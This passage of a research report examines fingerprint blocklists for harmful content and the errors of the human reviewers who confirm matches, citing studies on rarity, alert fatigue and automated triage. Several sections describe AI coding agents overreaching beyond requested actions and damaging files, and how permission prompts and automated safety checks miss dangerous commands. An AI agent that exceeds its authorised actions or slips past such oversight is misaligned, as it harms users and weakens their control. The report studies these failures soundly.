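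A second test used 50 of the 959 election pictures. PIXELMOD flagged 10,172 pictures, 96 of them wrongly, so its precision was again about 99%. Its reported miss rate was 2.06% of 10,387 relevant pictures, which rises to about 3% if the 96 errors aren't counted as catches. Twitter had labelled only 521 of the 10,387. A platform may leave most copies of a picture unlabelled even after judging it misleading.

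Reading the text increased the processing time from 0.02 seconds a picture with PDQ alone to 0.22 seconds. But this step runs only after a visual match, so it would add little to the total time if matches were rare. An operator could use a slower second check in the same way, such as a language model or a reviewer, though its workload would depend on the number of false matches.

The check covers the text inside a picture but not the purpose of the post. If someone shares a false electoral map to debunk it, PIXELMOD would still flag the post because the picture and its words are the same. Paudel and colleagues assumed that any picture similar to a misleading one in both appearance and text was also misleading, so their precision figures count such a match as correct. This mistake is fairly mild if the platform only adds a warning label, but more serious if it deletes the post.

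Adding the post's text to the CLIP embedding didn't help in the one comparison that tried it. Precision fell from 88.3% to 86.2%, and the catch rate fell from 82.8% to 81.0%. The researchers suggest this is because CLIP was trained on pictures with descriptive captions, whereas people on social media combine text and pictures less directly. A model that classifies posts by their purpose might do better than one that measures similarity.

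GIFCT's database probably contains many entries of this kind. About 91% of its fingerprints are labelled by type of behaviour, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. A journalist or researcher might post the same footage to report on it. GIFCT lets each member decide how to treat a match, so members can keep such posts up, but only if they check matches before removing them.

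For text, a second check based on shared words would not be enough, because advice that quotes a blackmail threat shares words with the threat. The check would have to determine whether the text is a threat or a warning about one, much as MEMBRANE is meant to do.

### Legal duties to match

A shared database protects people only on services that use it, and companies in the United States can largely choose whether to do so. They must report child abuse material once they know about it, but using NCMEC's list is voluntary. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and 78 had access to the list at the end of that year. Five companies made more than three quarters of the reports. More known material may therefore get through because services don't use a shared database than because of weaknesses in any fingerprint.

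Matching used to be voluntary in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms responsible for removing illegal content, and Ofcom's codes of practice under the Act now require services to use matching to detect child abuse images. In November 2026, new Ofcom rules extended matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. As more services must use matching, correct entries will stop more copies, but a wrong entry in a shared list could also cause removals in more places. The entry for the Colombian cartoon affected one company's platforms, and that company could correct it. With a shared list, the service that receives the complaints may not be able to change the entry.

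Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. The UK SIC expects more platforms to use StopNCII to help them comply.

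## Studies of the people who confirm matches

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. If they confirm a match on a harmless output, that output may be added to the store, where it will match other harmless outputs. Rejecting a match on a harmful output lets it through, along with later variants that a new entry would have caught. In the earlier example of a service with 1,000 entries, the filter flags about 80 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones a day, so reviewers have many opportunities for both mistakes.

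Research on similar jobs suggests three causes: habit, the rarity of real cases, and workload. They usually occur together, but an operator needs to tell them apart because a remedy for one can make another worse. Participants in the studies below approved computer commands, classified blood cells, prescribed drugs or investigated security alarms, but none confirmed blocklist matches.

### Habit from repeated prompts

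Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

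The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943, hardly more than the check alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why about five in six testers approved the command near the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of habit from the effect of dangerous prompts being rare.

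In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they evidently still object to some things. The gap between these rates doesn't measure inattention, because most commands are safe and users can reject a harmless plan simply because they dislike it. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

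Anthropic was testing its own product, in an announcement that promoted it, and the testers had none of their own projects at risk. They were also approving commands, not confirming matches, and habit can cause different errors in the two tasks. People who approve permission prompts out of habit let dangerous commands through. A blocklist reviewer who sees mostly false flags would get used to rejecting them and miss harmful outputs. A reviewer who checks exact fingerprint matches, nearly all of them correct, would get used to confirming them and let harmless items into the store.

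Some prompts are also impossible to judge well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, with some reports falling into both groups. Blocklist reviewers have a similar problem when the store holds only fingerprints.

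### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss things more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

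Asking several people and taking the majority verdict usually reduces errors, but here it increased them. If each of three reviewers independently recognises a harmful item with probability *p*, the chance that at least two do so is

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.489, all three reviewers recognise a harmful item with probability 0.117, and exactly two do with probability 0.367. A majority therefore recognises it with probability 0.484, and the miss rate rises from 51.1% to 51.6%. Under this formula, majority voting raises the miss rate whenever *p* is below one half. The table also shows a rule that counts an item as harmful if any of the three reviewers says it is.

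| Each reviewer catches | Majority of three catches | At least one of three catches |
|---|---|---|
| 48.9% | 48.4% | 86.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

Real reviewers' errors are not independent, because the same low prevalence biases all of them and some items are hard for everyone. In the students' data, misses at 10% prevalence increased as the number of votes rose from one to seven.

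Epping and colleagues then tested two remedies on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants got feedback only on the third of the pictures whose labels were already known. Of the unlabelled pictures, 20% showed cancerous cells. Of the known pictures, 20% were cancerous for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants gave yes-or-no answers and others estimated a probability.

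Participants missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled pictures when half of the known pictures were cancerous, but they raised more false alarms. When 20% of the known pictures were cancerous, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities instead missed clearly fewer.

The largest gain came from correcting the probabilities afterwards. If *p* is the stated probability, the corrected value *f* satisfies

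ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = α ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + β.

The researchers chose α and β to fit the known pictures. If α and β are both 1 and the average estimate is 40%, the correction raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.81, a probability of 64%, so the picture now counts as positive. Correcting only each person's estimates raised individual misses to about 60%, but correcting the group average as well cut the group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. The correction worked because the averages were consistently too low. In one set of labels, about three quarters of the pictures with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous.

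Classifiers trained on the uncorrected yes-or-no labels made similar errors. They missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly fewer than the labels did. A classifier trained on reviewers' verdicts is therefore likely to share much of their bias.

### Widening the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare after the first 200, people began to call purplish dots blue. Similar changes occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. They rejected more of the ambiguous proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

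In the dot experiments, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue would become rarer, or told or paid them to be consistent. A successful blocklist could create the same conditions. As fewer plainly harmful outputs reach the people who choose new entries, borderline ones may start to look harmful, and entries made from them will match more harmless outputs.

Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict between the two effects. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they learned after each answer whether it was right, and the same people called more dots blue when they did not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice their growing share of false alarms, while those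 without it notice only that they keep saying no.

The evidence that people miss rare cases is broader than the evidence for widening. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other items. Feedback after every answer strengthened this shift toward caution. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

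Experience does not appear to protect against the effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested experts and novices on blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback made both groups more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells, and that without feedback neither group's standard for reporting them changed reliably.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Epping and colleagues' students received no feedback during the main task and still missed half of the rare cells, perhaps because the researchers had told them how rare these were. A reviewer who knows that only one flag in fourteen is correct is in a similar position, so missing harm seems the more likely error when most flags are false. Widening seems more likely when reviewers don't know how common harmful outputs are and never learn whether their verdicts were right. An operator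 could check for either kind of drift by slipping old items back into the queue and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones.

### Workload and alert fatigue

Hospitals have studied reviewer fatigue longest, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode, or dismissed, between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of these overrides appropriate, so the override rates can't be used as error rates.

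Two studies show why doctors override so many alerts and why some overrides are dangerous. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, but the researchers had picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors accepted only 40% of warnings, even though the hospitals had already screened out many unimportant ones. Reviewers judged 338 of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often, so it may not be typical.

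Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of workload from those of habit. They examined about 1.3 million reminders to 112 clinicians on topics such as vaccinations and cancer screening.

| Possible cause | What happened to acceptance |
|---|---|
| More patient visits a year | No measurable change |
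| One more reminder per visit | Fell by 30% |
| Repeats' share of reminders up by 5 percentage points | Fell by 10% |
| More months since a new reminder appeared | No pattern of decline |

The last result counts against a simple version of the habit explanation, in which people gradually stop responding to any alert they see often. It covers only six new reminders, though, and an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite found a decline from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a narrowly targeted genetic warning for five years, and doctors accepted 60% to 66% of the alerts each year. People may keep paying attention to an alert that is usually worth reading.

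Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians without assigning them to different workloads, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the result. If the result applies to blocklists, the number and repetitiveness of flags matter more than how busy reviewers are overall.

A security centre can receive far more alerts than its staff can check. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, studied 115 million network alerts that one research centre recorded over four years. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. If its nine staff had done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had between 2 and 11 seconds for each alert. In practice, they could not have looked at most of them, and from 2020 a router handled some automatically.

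About 49% of the alerts were "benign triggers", which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, attributes most false alarms to benign triggers, based on interviews with 21 security practitioners. The equivalent for a blocklist is a match on harmless text that quotes a threat, such as the advice for victims of blackmail.

Even with enough time, careful reviewers cannot catch harmful outputs that the filter failed to flag, because they only see matches. Similarly, in Yang and colleagues' study, no one could have detected four of the 11 successful attacks from the network alerts.

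*Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) found no obvious harm from false alarms in a controlled experiment where 51 people each classified 50 security alerts. Participants classified 75% of alerts correctly on average when half were false alarms, and 76% when 86% were false alarms. But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because anyone who dismissed every alert in the second group would have scored about 86%. The typical participant also finished in under 16 minutes, which is too short a time to show what happens over a shift.

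The term "alert fatigue" covers several of these problems. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, say it occurs when any of three measures exceeds what a centre can tolerate: the share of alerts nobody investigates, the false-positive rate, or the fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. An operator should measure these separately. More staff can clear a backlog, for example, but may not help if each reviewer still rarely sees a harmful output.

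### How mistakes reach the store

Suppose reviewers check the 80 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs flagged in the example, and every output they confirm becomes a blocklist entry. If they confirm 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones, they add 72 harmful outputs and 50 harmless ones. Of the 122 new entries, 41% are harmless, even though the reviewers judged almost 95% of the flagged outputs correctly.

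The next table compares these reviewers with two invented alternatives.

| Reviewers | Harmful outputs added | Harmless outputs added | Harmless share of new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm 90% of harmful and 5% of harmless flags | 72 | 50 | 41% |
| Miss rare cases: confirm 50% and 1% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| Have widened the category: confirm 95% and 20% | 76 | 200 | 72% |

The reviewers who miss half of the harmful flags keep the store's share of harmless entries lowest, so an operator who looks only at the quality of new entries could mistake them for the best team. Reviewers who confirm 72 harmful outputs can keep the harmless share below 5% only if they confirm fewer than four of the 1,000 harmless flags.

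Adding harmless outputs to the store by mistake can also lead to more such mistakes. In the earlier example, each correct entry adds about one false flag a day. Suppose each harmless entry adds ten, because it resembles ordinary material. The first day's 72 correct entries then add about 72 false flags a day, and the 50 harmless ones add about 500, so reviewers see roughly 1,570 harmless flags on the second day. If they still confirm 5% of them, about 79 more harmless outputs enter the store, and the harmless share of new entries rises from 41% on the first day to 52% on the second.

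This calculation assumes that reviewers' error rates stay the same as harmful flags become rarer. The prevalence effect would probably make reviewers confirm fewer matches, both correct and incorrect, which would slow the contamination but let more harmful outputs through. An operator could also record confirmed matches without storing them as new entries. This would keep mistaken confirmations from adding bad entries to the store, but the store would also gain no entries from altered copies.

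Wrong rejections can last as well, especially if the operator turns them into exceptions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to a public collection of security rules. When a rule causes false alarms, an analyst can add an exclusion so that the rule ignores a particular circumstance. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% remained in force after three years. Many were no doubt correct, but a list of matches to ignore could grow in the same way if nobody is assigned to review it. Wrong blocklist entries may be easier to notice because users complain about them, although Meta's entry for the police cartoon did a lot of damage before anyone removed it.

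### Remedies for reviewer error

Showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action separately, while another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about actions such as spending money or deleting files.

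The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of overreach that people blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower when they used them. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically.

In Yan's study, participants who judged every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but overreach made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, and each of Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command. If people miss these cases mainly because they are rare, removing prompts helps only when it raises the share of real cases among the remaining prompts.

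For a blocklist, repeated prompts are probably the safest to remove. A reviewer could give one verdict on a whole group of nearly identical matches, which would reduce the repetition that Ancker and colleagues linked to lower acceptance. However, a mistaken verdict would then apply to the entire group.

Planting known cases in the queue measures how many harmful items reviewers miss, much as *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes to measure security centres by injecting artificial attacks. It also makes it possible to give reviewers feedback. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who missed rare fake identity cards, points out that nobody can give a screener feedback on real cases, because if someone already knew the answer, the screener would be unnecessary.

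The mix of known cases matters because feedback that reflects how rare targets really are can increase misses. Epping and colleagues reduced misses by using a balanced mix. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in the long stretches that followed.

Balanced feedback would give reviewers more work and add more wrong entries to a blocklist. If known cases made up a third of the queue, as on DiagnosUs, reviewers would have to check 540 items a day on top of the 1,080 flags, and 270 of those 540 would be harmful. Among the 1,080 flags, catching another ten percentage points of the harmful outputs would add eight correct entries, but confirming another ten points of the harmless ones would add 100 wrong entries. Balanced feedback therefore suits decisions about blocking a single output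 better than decisions about what enters the store, unless a second check follows.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks only the 122 confirmed outputs, and an output enters the store only if both reviewers confirm it. This adds 11% to the work. If their errors are independent, about 65 harmful outputs and two or three harmless ones remain, so the harmless share falls from 41% to about 4%. If the second reviewer instead repeats half of the first one's wrong confirmations, because both mistake the same lookalikes for harmful outputs, the share is about 28%. The second review also can't recover the eight harmful outputs that the first reviewer rejected.

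The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts should depend on what the operator is deciding. Acting on any one reviewer's confirmation catches more harmful outputs, while requiring agreement keeps more harmless ones out of the store. If three independent reviewers each wrongly confirm 5% of harmless flags, acting on any one confirmation raises that rate to 14%, and requiring a majority lowers it to 0.7%. An operator could block an output provisionally when one reviewer confirms the match but store it only when several agree.

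Automated triage has the strongest results among these remedies. The check in Anthropic's experiment did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the check's two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, then a slower step reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
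|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the final figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The company says the system is not a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

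The second stage removed about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms, but also 11% of the dangerous actions it had caught. If a second stage did equally well on the blocklist's flags, reviewers would receive about 71 harmful outputs and 47 harmless ones instead of 80 and 1,000. The queue would be about a ninth as long and mostly harmful, which would ease both workload and rarity. At the reviewers' original error rates, only two or three of the 66 new entries would be harmless. The real number would probably be higher, because the harmless outputs that get past the second stage are likely to be the ones that most resemble harmful outputs.

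It is less certain how well such systems work in daily use. Ndichu and colleagues found 87 core studies of automated alert screening, but only a few had tested a system in a working security centre. Most relied on standard test collections or simulations.

Triage also leaves some outputs unreviewed. In the example, the second stage would discard about 960 flags a day, nine of them harmful. A random sample of 100 discarded flags would contain about one harmful output, so harmful outputs would be even rarer for the people checking the sample than for reviewers of the original queue. The people checking the sample would therefore need planted cases most, and their verdicts would not need to add anything to the store.
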